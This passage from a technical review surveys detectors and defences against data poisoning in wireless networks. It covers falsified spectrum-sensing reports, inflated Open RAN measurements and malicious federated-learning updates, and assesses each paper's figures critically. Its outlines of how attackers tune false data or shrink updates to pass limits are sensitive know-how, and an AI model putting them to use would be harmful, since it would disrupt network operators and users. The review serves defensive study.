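The limit removed roughly three-quarters of the damage at every level of attack. When nobody attacked, it quadrupled wrong decisions, from about 6 to 23 a day with 30-second rounds. Whether the limit is worth using depends on how often attacks happen, but the increase in wrong decisions is small in absolute terms.

The limit was much less effective as the only defence. With eight malicious sensors, it reduced disruption from 85% to 27%, while four existing methods reduced it to between 31% and 38%. The limit therefore works best alongside another detector. Luo and colleagues also chose the two constants using results from their own attack, so the figures may somewhat overstate the defence's effectiveness.

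Checking every possible group would be slow, since 20 sensors form more than a million groups. Luo and colleagues found that checking groups of more than four sensors added almost nothing, so the centre can check only the 6,195 groups of up to four.

The table also shows that the number of malicious sensors matters a great deal. In *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) similarly found, from theory and simulation, that the attack's effect depends mainly on the share of compromised devices and much less on changes in the radio channel.

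### Looking for decisions that are too close

Several of the researchers who developed the influence limit later criticised how much computing it required and how it affected sensing. *Detecting Adversarial Spectrum Attacks via Distance to Decision Boundary Statistics* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector based on how close readings lie to the boundary between "free" and "occupied". If an attacker changes readings just enough to reverse a decision, the altered readings will often lie close to that boundary.

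The anomaly score is based on the distance from a set of reports *x* to that boundary, the smallest change that would leave the classifier undecided:

$$d(x)=\min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{such that}\quad f_0(x+\delta)=f_1(x+\delta)$$

$f_0$ and $f_1$ are the classifier's scores for the two answers. Suppose four sensors report, and the centre declares the channel occupied if their readings add up to more than 100. Readings that total 120 are 20/√4 = 10 from the boundary. An attacker who lowers the total to 99 makes the centre declare the channel free, but the readings are then only 0.5 from the boundary.

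A weak broadcast can also produce a close decision, so one close decision does not prove an attack. The detector therefore collects the distances from a series of rounds and compares their distribution with that of the training data, using the same largest-gap statistic as the influence limit. In experiments on real spectrum data, it typically detected 97% to 99% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

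These rates are for detecting whether an attack is under way. The distance describes all the sensors' reports together, so an alarm does not identify which sensor sent false data. The alarm would have to trigger a further response, such as switching on the influence limit, which would then have no drawbacks the rest of the time. Zhao and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Spectrum detectors since 2025

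Recent studies have mostly combined or refined the older ideas, usually testing them against simpler attackers than the one Luo and colleagues built. *Development of a Model for Detecting Spectrum Sensing Data Falsification Attack* combines trust scores with a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Its radio testbed in Bogotá had three honest users and one attacker. The two classifiers scored 96% and 88% at recognising the licensed transmitter during an attack. These scores are little evidence of how well they identified the attacker.

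The larger tests were simulations. With 20 devices, six of them malicious, adding trust scores raised detection accuracy from 83.5% to 94.2% and lowered the false-positive rate from 14.1% to 5.6%. But the simulation assumed that honest devices would agree with the fusion centre 90% of the time and malicious ones 30%. Trust scores are almost certain to work if attackers disagree with the centre that often. The paper acknowledges that a large enough coalition could temporarily control the decision before the scores distinguish malicious devices from honest ones, and that new users need time to build a record.

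A sliding window counts only recent rounds, so a device cannot use an old record of honest reports to offset new false ones. Wang, Gong and Zhu (2025), in *Cooperative Spectrum Sensing Method Against Spectrum Sensing Data Falsification Attacks*, combine such a window with multiscale entropy, a measure of how irregular a sequence is over both short and long stretches. In simulations with frequent false reports, their method detected more malicious devices than two older methods, by an average of 3.56% and 0.77% when attackers acted alone and 6.45% and 36.92% when they colluded. They note that the reliability of the global decision still limits detection, which is the weakness a learning attacker exploits.

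*A hybrid ensembling and autoencoder scheme for improving sensing reliability* (Gul, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct normal data, to remove false readings before the centre combines the rest. The paper's accuracy figure of more than 99% is for a different component, which chooses how long to sense.

Reversing false reports may work better than removing them. A device that always reports the opposite of the truth is as informative as an honest one if the centre knows to reverse its answers. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attack- and Channel-Aware Decision Fusion for RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, found in simulations that reversing and using malicious reports worked better than a traditional filter that discarded them. Reversing them requires a good estimate of how the attacker behaves, and an attacker who lies only occasionally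 gives the centre less to reverse.

### What base stations tell the controller

A detector can check spectrum sensors' reports against one another because the sensors all measure the same channel. Open RAN measurements allow fewer checks, since each record describes one user's connection and no other device measures how much data that user received in the last second. The detector can still compare the record with that user's recent history.

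The records are key performance measurements (KPMs). In experiments by Alimohammadi and colleagues, each record contained a user's speed, the number of radio resource blocks in use and the number of packets per second, with separate figures for upload and download. Base stations send the records over the E2 interface, and the controller's applications act on them within 10 milliseconds to one second. An application might move a user to another cell, give a service more capacity or switch off a cell to save energy.

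Alimohammadi and colleagues judged false measurements to be most dangerous for traffic steering and energy saving. If false measurements make a group of cells look nearly empty, the controller may switch the cells off and disconnect the people using them. This ranking comes from reasoning about typical applications, not from measurements of damage in a network.

### Reading a record in its context

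Alimohammadi and colleagues collected data by running a commercial emulator for three hours with 50 users and three base stations. Half the users had ordinary broadband connections, and the rest had connections designed for high reliability and short delays. Each connected user produced one record a second.

The researchers then replaced the real records with false ones for randomly selected users and periods. They described each selected user's six measurements with a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in six dimensions. They multiplied its mean and covariance by a factor between 1.2 and 1.5 and took the false values from the resulting distribution.

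Such changes are hard to see in a single record. Suppose a user's download speed averages 10 megabits per second with a standard deviation of 2. A factor of 1.2 raises the average to 12 and the standard deviation to 2.2. A single reading of 12 is quite normal, since the real speed would exceed it about 16% of the time. An average of 12 over ten readings in a row is much more unusual. If the readings were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of only 2/√10 = 0.63, so 12 would be more than three standard deviations too high. Real readings tend to resemble the ones just before them, so a longer history helps less than this calculation suggests.

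The detector was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It reads the records in order and carries a list of numbers *c*, its memory, from each record to the next:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde{c}_t$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The entries of $f_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old memory is kept, while those of $i_t$ set how much of the new content $\tilde{c}_t$ is added. The network computes all three from the current record and its previous output. After the last record, a final layer estimates the probability that the data are poisoned, and this estimate is the anomaly score. A speed of 12 can therefore get a low score after a gradual rise and a high score after a sudden jump.

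As the researchers gave the network longer sequences, its detection rate rose from 62% to 99% and false alarms became rarer. It detected strongly inflated values more easily than slightly inflated ones. Each decision took 40 to 50 milliseconds, which Alimohammadi and colleagues describe as well within the limit for the controller. That is true for an application that acts once a second, but one that acts every 10 milliseconds would have to decide before the detector had finished.

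The inputs also included the time and the user's identity number, which could have made the test too easy. If training and test records came from the same periods, the network could have learned which users were under attack at which times without learning much about false measurements. The researchers do not say how they divided the records. In their next experiment, they reduced this problem by testing the detector on a live stream.

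### Inside a working controller

Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, installed an LSTM detector as an application in FlexRIC, a working controller connected to the emulator. The set-up again had 50 users and three base stations. An attacker program altered measurements on their way to the controller, and the detector examined the records in sequences of ten. Records that passed went into a shared database for the other applications, and the system dropped the rest.

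The detector caught between 97.99% and 99.40% of the poisoned records, depending on the amplification factor, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% to 0.02%. With 50 users reporting every second, a rate of 0.01% wrongly flags about 18 clean records an hour. The strength of the attack made little difference this time, with detection at 98.29% for a factor of 1.2 and 99.00% for 1.5.

The researchers compared four kinds of network:

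| Network | How it reads the sequence | Adjustable parameters | Time per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | In order, with a memory | 131,076 | 0.15 ms |
| GRU | In order, with a simpler memory | 89,732 | 0.13 ms |
| Transformer | Compares all records with one another | 71,812 | 0.14 ms |
| 1D-CNN | Slides small filters along the sequence | 34,436 | 0.05 ms |

All four models detected more than 97.9% of the poisoned records, with false-alarm rates typically no higher than 0.07%. The 1D-CNN was three times as fast as the LSTM but raised more false alarms, so the researchers kept the LSTM and suggested the 1D-CNN when speed matters most. Alimohammadi and colleagues take the similar results as evidence that the method is robust. The results may also be similar because the poisoned records were easy to recognise, since even the smallest network found nearly all of them.

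The time per record looks far shorter than the 40 to 50 milliseconds in the first study, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The first paper does not report how many records its figure covers, and the new LSTM has fewer than half as many parameters as the old one's first layer alone.

An application that uses only checked data must wait for the detector to process the whole batch, so the delay grows with the number of users. The detector took 7.1 milliseconds on average for 50 users and 74.2 milliseconds for 500. With a second filter that inspects incoming messages for known attack patterns, the total delay before data reached a test application was 7.3 milliseconds for 50 users and 76.7 for 500. The application acted once a second and still finished on time. If the delay keeps growing in proportion, it would be about 150 milliseconds for 1,000 users, though the researchers did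 not test that many.

Applications that cannot wait for the detector may read the raw reports. This keeps them fast but unprotected by it, so an attacker would have good reason to target them.

### What the detection rates leave out

Alimohammadi and colleagues call their method anomaly detection, but in both studies the LSTM learned from examples of clean and poisoned data, rather than learning only normal traffic and flagging everything else. The poisoned examples used in training and testing were also generated the same way. The results therefore show that the detector can recognise this kind of inflation, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle an attack it has never seen.

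The way the false records were generated may also leave traces that a real attacker would avoid. If the researchers drew each false record independently, the values would jump from one second to the next in a way that real traffic does not. The LSTM could then be detecting these jumps instead of the inflation. An attacker who multiplied every real measurement by 1.2 would keep the natural rises and falls, and might be harder to catch. An experiment comparing the two attacks would be fairly easy to run.

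The tests also covered only inflated values, while some of the most harmful examples in the first paper involve low ones. An attacker would report too little use to have a cell switched off or a service's capacity cut. A detector trained on inflated records might mistake a false drop for an ordinary quiet period, since quiet periods are common.

The false-alarm rate was also measured on unusually orderly data. Alimohammadi and colleagues used a testbed without fading, interference or other radio-channel effects. In a real network, a user's connection speed may halve within seconds when they walk behind a building, but the emulated users never experienced drops of this kind. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that the detector may raise false alarms if its training data do not cover the full range of normal conditions, and that it could miss slow, stealthy poisoning.

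Both studies are about protecting live control, but they measured detection and delay. The test application looked for signalling storms, in which an attacker switches radio units on and off to force large numbers of users to change cells. The researchers recorded when data reached the application. They did not test whether poisoned records would have changed its conclusions or whether the detector would have prevented such changes.

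### From the live stream to the training data

A controller that drops flagged records before storing them also protects any model later trained on its database. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 50,000 of a million incoming records, and the detector catches 98% of the poisoned ones with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. The controller then stores 1,000 poisoned records and wrongly drops 95 clean ones. This reduces the poisoned share from 5% to about 0.1% without a separate screening step before training.

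Neither study trained a model on the filtered data, so how much filtering would help a retrained model is unknown. The 1,000 poisoned records that remain would be the ones that most resemble normal traffic. They may be less harmful for that reason, or they may cause most of the attack's damage. Dropping records also leaves gaps in a user's history, which would have to be filled for a forecaster that takes one value per second.

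The detector checks only the reports that reach the controller over E2, so the training data may bypass it. Mayhoub and colleagues explain that most Open RAN models train in the management layer, which collects its data over another interface, O1. An attacker who has taken over a base station could send false figures over both interfaces, and the detector would stop only those sent over E2. To protect the training data, the operator would have to train on the controller's checked database or install a similar detector on O1.

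Spectrum reports can also become training data. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) considers attackers who poison the data of spectrum-sensing models to disrupt every channel or cause errors on particular ones. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the attack could not damage the fusion centre's classifier, because it had already been trained and the researchers knew each channel's true state. A working fusion centre might retrain on old reports, using its own past decisions as labels. Each attack that caused a wrong decision would then add a training example with false readings and a wrong label, close to the classifier's decision boundary.

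The influence limit would reduce the number of wrong labels, but the false readings would stay in the log because the limit only gives suspicious reports less weight. A fusion centre could use the same reduced weights in training. The boundary-distance detector would not show which reports to remove, but it could mark the period of an attack. The operator could then leave that whole period out of the training data, which would also remove the honest reports it contains.

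## What can be checked when the raw data never leave the device?

The fusion centre and the Open RAN controller can inspect the measurements they receive. In federated learning, the server receives only a model update from each client, so any detector on the server has to work from those updates. In simulations, simple checks on updates stopped the crudest attacks from wrecking the model, especially when the server also averaged the updates in a way that resists extreme values. But most studies report how well the final model worked, not how many malicious clients the detector caught. Some techniques that protect clients' privacy also hide the individual updates from the server, so it can't check them.

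### One update for a thousand records

If a client with *N* records trains for a single step, its update is

$$\Delta_k=-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

Here ℓ is the model's error on one record, ∇ℓ is the direction of change in the parameters θ that would raise that error fastest, and η sets the step size. The update is therefore an average over all the client's records.

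Suppose 950 clean records each push a parameter up by 1, and 50 poisoned records each push it down by 10. The average push is (950 − 500)/1,000 = 0.45. An honest client in an unusual place might send the same number. The server cannot identify the 50 poisoned records from this average, and if it rejects the update, it also loses the contribution of the 950 clean ones. Real clients usually take many training steps before sending an update, which mixes the records' effects further.

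Poisoned data do harm only by changing the model, and the server can see those changes in the updates it receives. A trigger that is invisible in a radio recording may still move the parameters in an unusual direction.

A client that trains normally on poisoned data, such as mislabelled records, still sends an average of gradients, so its update will often have an ordinary size, whereas an attacker who rewrites the update can give it any size. Most of the experiments on wireless traffic and edge devices test rewritten updates, and a defence that stops those may do little against poisoned data.

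### Size, distance and angle

The simplest anomaly score for an update is its size, $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A server can also measure the distance between two updates, $\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert_2$, or the angle between them. The usual measure of angle is the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)=\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert_2}$$

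Cosine similarity is 1 if the updates point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. We can see why the choice of measure matters in a model with only two parameters, where a typical update is (3, 4).

| Update | Size | Distance from (3, 4) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: (4, 3) | 5 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| Multiplied by ten: (30, 40) | 50 | 45 | 1 |
| Reversed: (−3, −4) | 5 | 10 | −1 |

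Distance separates both the multiplied and the reversed update from the honest one here, whereas the multiplied update can't be detected by its angle or the reversed one by its size. Distance becomes less reliable when honest clients differ a lot.

An isolation forest, the random-splitting method used earlier on radio recordings, can score updates or individual records. Its score is

$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$$

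where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate item *x*, and *c*(*n*) is the number expected among *n* items. With 256 items, *c* is about 10.2. An item that ends up alone after five splits scores 0.71, and one that takes the expected number scores 0.5.

### Flagging clients or averaging robustly

A server that flags a client can leave out that client's update and investigate. Robust averaging combines the updates so that a few extreme values have little influence, without flagging any client. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter, and the trimmed mean discards the largest and smallest values before averaging. If five clients send 1, 2, 2, 3 and 1,000 for some parameter, the plain average is 201.6, the median is 2, and the mean without the two extremes is about 2.3.

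Multi-Krum combines the two approaches. For *n* updates and *q* suspected attackers, it scores each update by its total distance to its *n* − *q* − 2 nearest neighbours, then averages a fixed number of the lowest-scoring updates. It leaves out the same number of clients in every round, even if all of them are honest. Robust averaging thus has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense, but it still discards updates from honest clients.

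These rules also need honest clients to outnumber malicious ones in each round, which is a stronger condition than an honest majority overall.

### A very loose limit on size

Zheng and Li tested both approaches on the same traffic records used to test adjacent distance, again with 20 malicious cells out of 100. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked ten cells at random and combined their updates.

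The attackers rewrote their updates without cooperating. Each took the latest change to the shared model, reversed it, adjusted the result to increase the forecasting error on its own data, and multiplied it by 1,000 or more. Their updates were still similar because they all started by reversing the same change.

Robust averaging alone failed under this attack. On average, only two of the ten cells selected each round were malicious, but the number varied. The chance of drawing at least five malicious cells is about 2.5% in one round and 92% over 100 rounds. Multi-Krum kept six of the ten updates, so whenever five or more were malicious, it kept at least one of them, and a single update that large could ruin the model.

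The median's collapse depends partly on the small rounds, because 20 attackers cannot make up half of a round with more than 40 clients. Zheng and Li are therefore incorrect when they write that the median has this weakness however many clients the server selects. Larger rounds would help, but they require more communication.

Their detector puts two limits on an update's size. Let $\mu_t$ be the median size in round *t*, and $\sigma_t$ the median absolute deviation of the sizes, as in the median test on radio signals. An update is acceptable only if

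$$\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le 40\,\mu_t\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert\Delta\rVert_2\le\mu_t+400\,\sigma_t$$

If five updates have sizes 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, then $\mu_t$ is 1.0 and $\sigma_t$ is 0.1, so the limits are 40 and 41. If the clients were much more alike and $\sigma_t$ were 0.01, the second limit would fall to 5. Zheng and Li chose the constants so that no honest update exceeded the limits in any of their experiments. The false-alarm rate on those data was therefore zero by design.

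The table gives the mean squared error on two of the six datasets.

| Attack and defence | Milan, calls | Trentino, texts |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 0.078 | 2.23 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 2.7 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Attack, Multi-Krum alone | 14,247 | 450 million |
| Attack, median alone | 3.2 million | 390,000 |
| Attack, size limits alone | 0.341 | 3.14 |
| Attack, size limits and Multi-Krum | 0.082 | 4.25 |
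| Attack, size limits and median | 0.088 | 4.27 |

The attackers in the last three rows knew about the limits and shrank their updates to pass. Zheng and Li designed these attacks to pass in every experiment, so the detection rate was effectively zero. The limits still reduced the damage the attackers could do.

A little arithmetic shows how this works. If *m* of *n* updates are malicious and none is larger than *L*, the malicious updates together can shift the average by at most

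$$\left\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\ \text{malicious}}\Delta_k\right\rVert_2\le\frac{m}{n}L$$

The attackers kept each update to at most about 11 times the size of the previous change to the shared model. Two attackers in a round of ten clients could therefore move the model by just over twice the previous change. Honest clients can repair this serious disturbance in later rounds, but they have no realistic chance of repairing a model whose parameters have moved a thousand times too far.

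On the Milan calls, the size limits alone left the error more than four times as high as without an attack. Adding Multi-Krum removed most of the remaining excess error, because it excluded the malicious updates in most rounds and the limits reduced the effect of those it missed. On the Trentino texts, adding Multi-Krum increased the error. Zheng and Li think robust averaging discarded useful information there, which seems plausible for an area whose cells may differ more. Even the better defence left the error on those texts 41% higher than without an attack.

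### Fake base stations and trimmed parameters

The fake base stations of Zhang and colleagues also rewrite updates, although the attack is called fake traffic injection. Each station sends back the model

$$\theta_{\text{fake}}=\theta^t+a\,(\hat\theta-\theta^t)$$

where $\theta^t$ is the current shared model and $\hat\theta$ is the attacker's chosen bad model. The multiplier *a* starts at 10 and changes as the attack proceeds. No false traffic record is involved, so screening records would not help.

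The proposed defence examines each parameter separately. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the values the stations send, discards values more than three standard deviations from the mean, and gives the remaining values less weight the further they lie from the mean. It can therefore discard a station's values for some parameters and still use its values for others.

Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on Milan internet traffic from 100 stations, 20% of them malicious. Against five older attacks, the mean squared error stayed at 0.086 or 0.087, almost the same as without an attack. Against their own attack it was 27.5, about 320 times the normal error. An error that large makes the forecasts useless, although Zhang and colleagues point out that all eight other averaging rules did worse, with errors of 100 or more.

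A limit of three standard deviations can miss attackers who all send the same false value. Suppose 20% of the stations send the value *A* for a parameter, and the others send 0. The mean is 0.2*A* and the standard deviation is 0.4*A*. The false values then lie 0.8*A*/0.4*A* = 2 standard deviations from the mean, however large *A* is. The limit would catch the attackers only if they made up less than 10% of the stations. The median-based limits of Zheng and Li avoid this problem as long as the attackers are a minority.

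If the defence had worked as described, it should also have performed poorly against some of the older attacks, in which the malicious stations send similar, hugely inflated updates. The version used in the experiments may have trimmed more values than the description says. When Zhang and colleagues set the cutoffs by hand to keep only values between the 30th and 70th percentiles, their own attack produced an error of 27.2, almost the same as with the default.

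The reported failure of the median is also puzzling. If a fifth of the stations are fake, the median of each parameter still lies within the range of the honest values. The fake stations could drag it a little in the same direction every round, but an older attack that also pushes towards a chosen model left the median's error at 0.086. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the result is weak evidence that this proportion of fake base stations can defeat the median.

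### Recomputing a suspicious update

The server could settle doubts about a rewritten update by repeating the client's training, but for that it would need the client's data. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Anomaly Analytics for Local Model Poisoning Attack*, propose a way to do this on encrypted data:

1. The server draws a boundary around the bulk of the updates with a one-class support vector machine, which learns from unlabelled examples, and treats everything outside as suspicious.
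2. Each suspected client sends its training data in encrypted form.
3. The server uses the encrypted data to compute the update that the client should have sent.
4. If the two updates differ, the server discards the client's version. Otherwise it clears the client.

Step 3 relies on functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key learn one chosen function of the encrypted data but not the data themselves. Only the first layer of a neural network uses the raw inputs directly, multiplying them by weights and adding up the results. The server can obtain those sums with the key and do the remaining calculations normally. A trusted third party has to manage the keys, and the labels get weaker protection than the inputs.

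The first check can flag clients liberally because flagged clients then go through the second. Shi and colleagues let it flag up to half of the clients. If 8 of 20 clients were malicious and the first check flagged those 8 plus 2 of the 12 honest clients, its false-alarm rate would be 17%. The two honest clients would have to encrypt and send their data, but the server would still use their updates.

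In the experiments, 100 simulated clients held pictures of handwritten digits, with only two digit classes per client, and the server selected 20 clients per round. Malicious clients added random noise, reversed the signs of their parameters, or shifted their updates by an amount within the natural spread of updates. With up to 40% malicious clients, the full method reached up to 89.95% accuracy, close to that of a model trained without an attack. The best robust averaging rules reached about 60%. The one-class detector alone handled weaker attacks but failed against the shifted updates. Shi and colleagues do not report its detection or false-alarm rate.

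Checking every client this way increased the time per round by about 64%, while checking only suspicious clients increased it by 27%. Shi and colleagues also built a prototype with seven Raspberry Pi computers, so the approach does not require powerful devices, though small images and networks keep the encryption manageable.

The check cannot detect poisoned data. If a client flips its labels but trains exactly as instructed, its update will match the server's calculation and the client will pass. Shi and colleagues say they consider only attackers who manipulate the update, but this limits the method's use in radio networks, where a device can train as instructed on signals that somebody else has tampered with. Requiring an exact match may also cause problems outside the laboratory, because two computers can get slightly different results from the same training if they process the records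 in a different order or round numbers differently.

### Starting from clients known to be honest

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who behave honestly in some rounds and send rewritten updates in others. The share of malicious updates changes from round to round, so the server cannot discard a fixed number. A clustering method that always splits the updates into two groups would remove honest ones in rounds without an attack.

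The server needs to know at least two clients that are certainly honest. It projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, then groups points that lie within a certain radius of one another. It chooses this radius from the distances between the known honest clients. For example, five such clients give ten distances, and the server might choose the third smallest. It keeps the group that contains the clients it used to set the radius, or the nearest group if they belong to none.

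Updates from honest clients with unusual data may lie just outside the group. EnCAgg therefore trains a small network to generate artificial points around the group's edge. When the server clusters the points again, these can link a nearby honest update to the group. The server then removes the artificial points and averages the real updates in the group with equal weight, so that no client gains influence by claiming to have more data.

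A mobile operator could probably vouch for a few of its own base stations, so the main requirement is not far-fetched. But two directions are very few for a model with many thousands of parameters. An update can look normal in both and differ in others. The mathematical analysis of EnCAgg reflects this. Its limit on the squared distance between an accepted malicious update and an honest one includes the term

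$$2(n-1)(d-2)\lambda_2$$

where *n* is the number of clients, *d* is the number of parameters, and $\lambda_2$ is the variance in the second of the two directions. This term grows with the size of the model, so the guarantee is weak for large networks. The experiments used pictures and news recommendations, not network data.

### Poisoned data and rewritten updates in the same test

*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) tests label flipping and rewritten updates separately on one system. The clients jointly train an intrusion detector, which recognises malicious traffic from hacked household devices such as cameras and doorbells. A trusted auditor checks the updates before the server combines them.

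The auditor fits a Gaussian mixture to the updates and adjusts it gradually from round to round. It then measures how far each update *x* lies from the centre μ of its cluster, allowing for the cluster's shape Σ:

$$M(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The auditor also checks how much a client's distance has changed since the last round. A client whose distances are 6.0, 6.1 and 5.9 is probably just unusual, whereas one that goes from 2.0 to 7.5 has changed its behaviour. An attacker who poisons from the first round could look as steady as an honest client with unusual data, so the auditor also limits the distance itself and the size of the update. It accepts updates that meet all three limits, gives less weight to those that violate them moderately and rejects those that violate them severely.

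The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when 20 clients had very different mixtures of traffic. The fourth column gives the lowest rate among three other defences: ShieldFL, FLTrust and FL-Defender.

| What malicious clients did | Plain averaging | Trimmed mean | Best of three other defences | SecureDyn-FL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled benign traffic as malicious | 1.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
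| Labelled malicious traffic as benign | 13.0% | 100% | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| Flipped both kinds of label | 14.7% | 50.5% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| Multiplied their updates | 50.9% | 51.3% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| All sent the same poisoned update | 51.7% | 25.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The first three rows show data poisoning and the last two show rewritten updates. Plain averaging resisted label flipping fairly well, since the honest clients diluted the effect, but it failed against rewritten updates. The trimmed mean did much worse than plain averaging against label flipping. It may have discarded the contributions of honest clients that held most of one kind of traffic, leaving a model that recognised only the other kind. A server that uses robust averaging to guard against rewritten updates can therefore make poisoned data more harmful.

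In each of the last three rows, attacks succeeded less often against another defence than against Soomro and colleagues' method, although they write that theirs consistently outperformed the others. Its strength is that no attack against it succeeded more than 7.2% of the time, while each of the three alternatives failed badly in at least two rows. They do not state what share of the clients was malicious in this comparison. They plot detection against false alarms but give no rates for a chosen threshold, and they ran that test on an older intrusion dataset. They also leave out attackers who cooperate or adapt to the defence.

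### Screening on the device

The device itself still has the records, so it can remove individual samples before training. Anley, Genovese and colleagues, in *FLIFRA*, combine this with a check on the server. Each device runs an isolation forest over its own data, removes the records with the highest scores and trains on the rest. (Parts of their description have the forest score model updates instead, but the published algorithm applies it to records.)

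The server then compares each client's update with the median update $\Delta_{\text{med}}$ and keeps a running reputation $R_i$:

$$S_i=1-\frac{\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_{\text{med}}\rVert_2}{\max_j\lVert\Delta_j-\Delta_{\text{med}}\rVert_2},\qquad R_i\leftarrow\alpha R_i+(1-\alpha)S_i$$

Suppose α is 0.8 and a client with a reputation of 0.9 sends the most distant update. It scores 0 for the round, and its reputation falls to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The server weights updates by reputation and ignores clients below a threshold. Because the score divides each distance by the largest one, at least one client scores 0 in every round, even when all clients are honest.

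FLIFRA is one of the few federated defences with published detection and false-alarm rates. They depend on the share of records that the forest is set to treat as anomalies:

| Assumed share of anomalies | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 85% | below 1% |
| 2% | above 90% | below 1.5% |
| 5% | above 95% | below 3% |

The reported rates may describe how well the whole system identified malicious clients, but Anley and colleagues do not say so. The rates cannot simply be the forest's error rates on individual records. A forest that removes the most anomalous 5% of records on each device would remove 5% of the clean records on an honest device, not less than 3%. If half of a malicious device's records were poisoned, the forest could catch at most a tenth of the poisoned ones.

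The effect of on-device screening on the finished model is clearer. The model was an intrusion detector, as in SecureDyn-FL, and Anley and colleagues tested it on three public datasets of network traffic with 10% to 40% of the clients poisoned. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On the BoT-IoT data with 40% of clients poisoned, the score was 82.7% with plain averaging, 89.4% with reputations alone and 92.9% with reputations and screening. Across all the tests, screening raised the score by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

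The screening also lengthens training. On BoT-IoT, a round took 2.2 minutes, compared with 1.2 for plain averaging. Anley and colleagues argue that faster learning makes up for this, since the model needed about 40 rounds instead of 50. By these figures, though, training still takes about 88 minutes in total, compared with 60 for plain averaging.

Screening on the device also depends on who controls it, since an attacker with full control can switch the filter off, or run it and rewrite the update afterwards. The filter is more useful when the device works as intended but its data are corrupted, as when a nearby transmitter interferes with its spectrum measurements. No check on the server can replace the filter in that case, because only the device can remove the affected records and still train on the rest.

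#### Processor load and temperature

Researchers at the University of Tartu have looked for signs of poisoned training in a device's processor load and temperature. This check can be done without the training data or the model update, and many devices already measure load and temperature.

The effect of poisoning on these readings should depend on the attack. Flipping labels barely changes the work in a training step, because the network does the same multiplications whatever the label is. The load could change if the poisoned data slowed convergence, if the attacker added many records, or if the device had to do the calculations for the attack. A client that skips training and sends made-up updates might even run cooler than usual.

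Sunlight, charging and other harmless causes, such as other applications, also heat up a device, so a detector would have to compare similar devices doing similar work or learn how each device normally behaves. It would also need readings from a part of the device that the attacker cannot alter, since hijacked software could report a normal temperature.

### When the server sees only the sum

Keeping the raw data on the device does not fully protect them, because an update can reveal much about the records used to compute it. When Soomro and colleagues attacked ordinary federated training, they could tell with 82% accuracy whether a particular record had been in the training data. With encrypted updates, the accuracy fell to 51%, which is close to guessing.

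Secure aggregation prevents such leaks by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 4, 6 and 5. A and B share 30, A and C share −12, and B and C share 7.

| Client | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
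| A | 4 | +30 − 12 | 22 |
| B | 6 | −30 + 7 | −17 |
| C | 5 | +12 − 7 | 10 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The server gets the correct total but cannot learn anything from the individual numbers. Real systems use much larger masks and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so even a hugely inflated update looks random. The server therefore cannot calculate the median update size, the distance between clients' updates or a client's reputation. It can detect an unusual total but cannot tell which client caused it.

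In SecureDyn-FL, an auditor checks the updates, but Soomro and colleagues do not fully explain how. Their encryption lets anyone add encrypted numbers, but calculating the distance *M*(*x*) also requires multiplying them. The auditor issues the clients' keys, so it could perhaps decrypt the updates. The clients would then have to trust it with the information they are hiding from the server. If the auditor cannot decrypt the updates, the calculation needs another cryptographic step that the paper does not describe.

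Other systems compute a particular score on encrypted updates. Soomro and colleagues describe ShieldFL, which computes cosine similarities this way, and a related design that first scales all updates to the same size. More powerful encryption allows more scores but takes more computing time, which is a problem for small devices. A size limit is easier to enforce. A client can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the hidden update is below the limit without learning anything else about it. This caps the damage as Zheng and Li's limits do, although the server would have to set the limit without seeing the update sizes in that round.

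#### Adding updates in the air

Wireless networks can also combine the updates before any computer receives them. In over-the-air aggregation, all clients transmit at the same time and on the same frequency, and their radio waves add up at the server's antenna. For one parameter, the server receives

$$y=\sum_k h_k b_k\Delta_k+w$$

where $h_k$ is the strength of client *k*'s channel, $b_k$ is the amount by which the client scales its signal, and *w* is noise. If every client chooses $b_k=1/h_k$, the server receives the sum of the updates plus noise. A hundred clients then need no more airtime than one, which is the main attraction.

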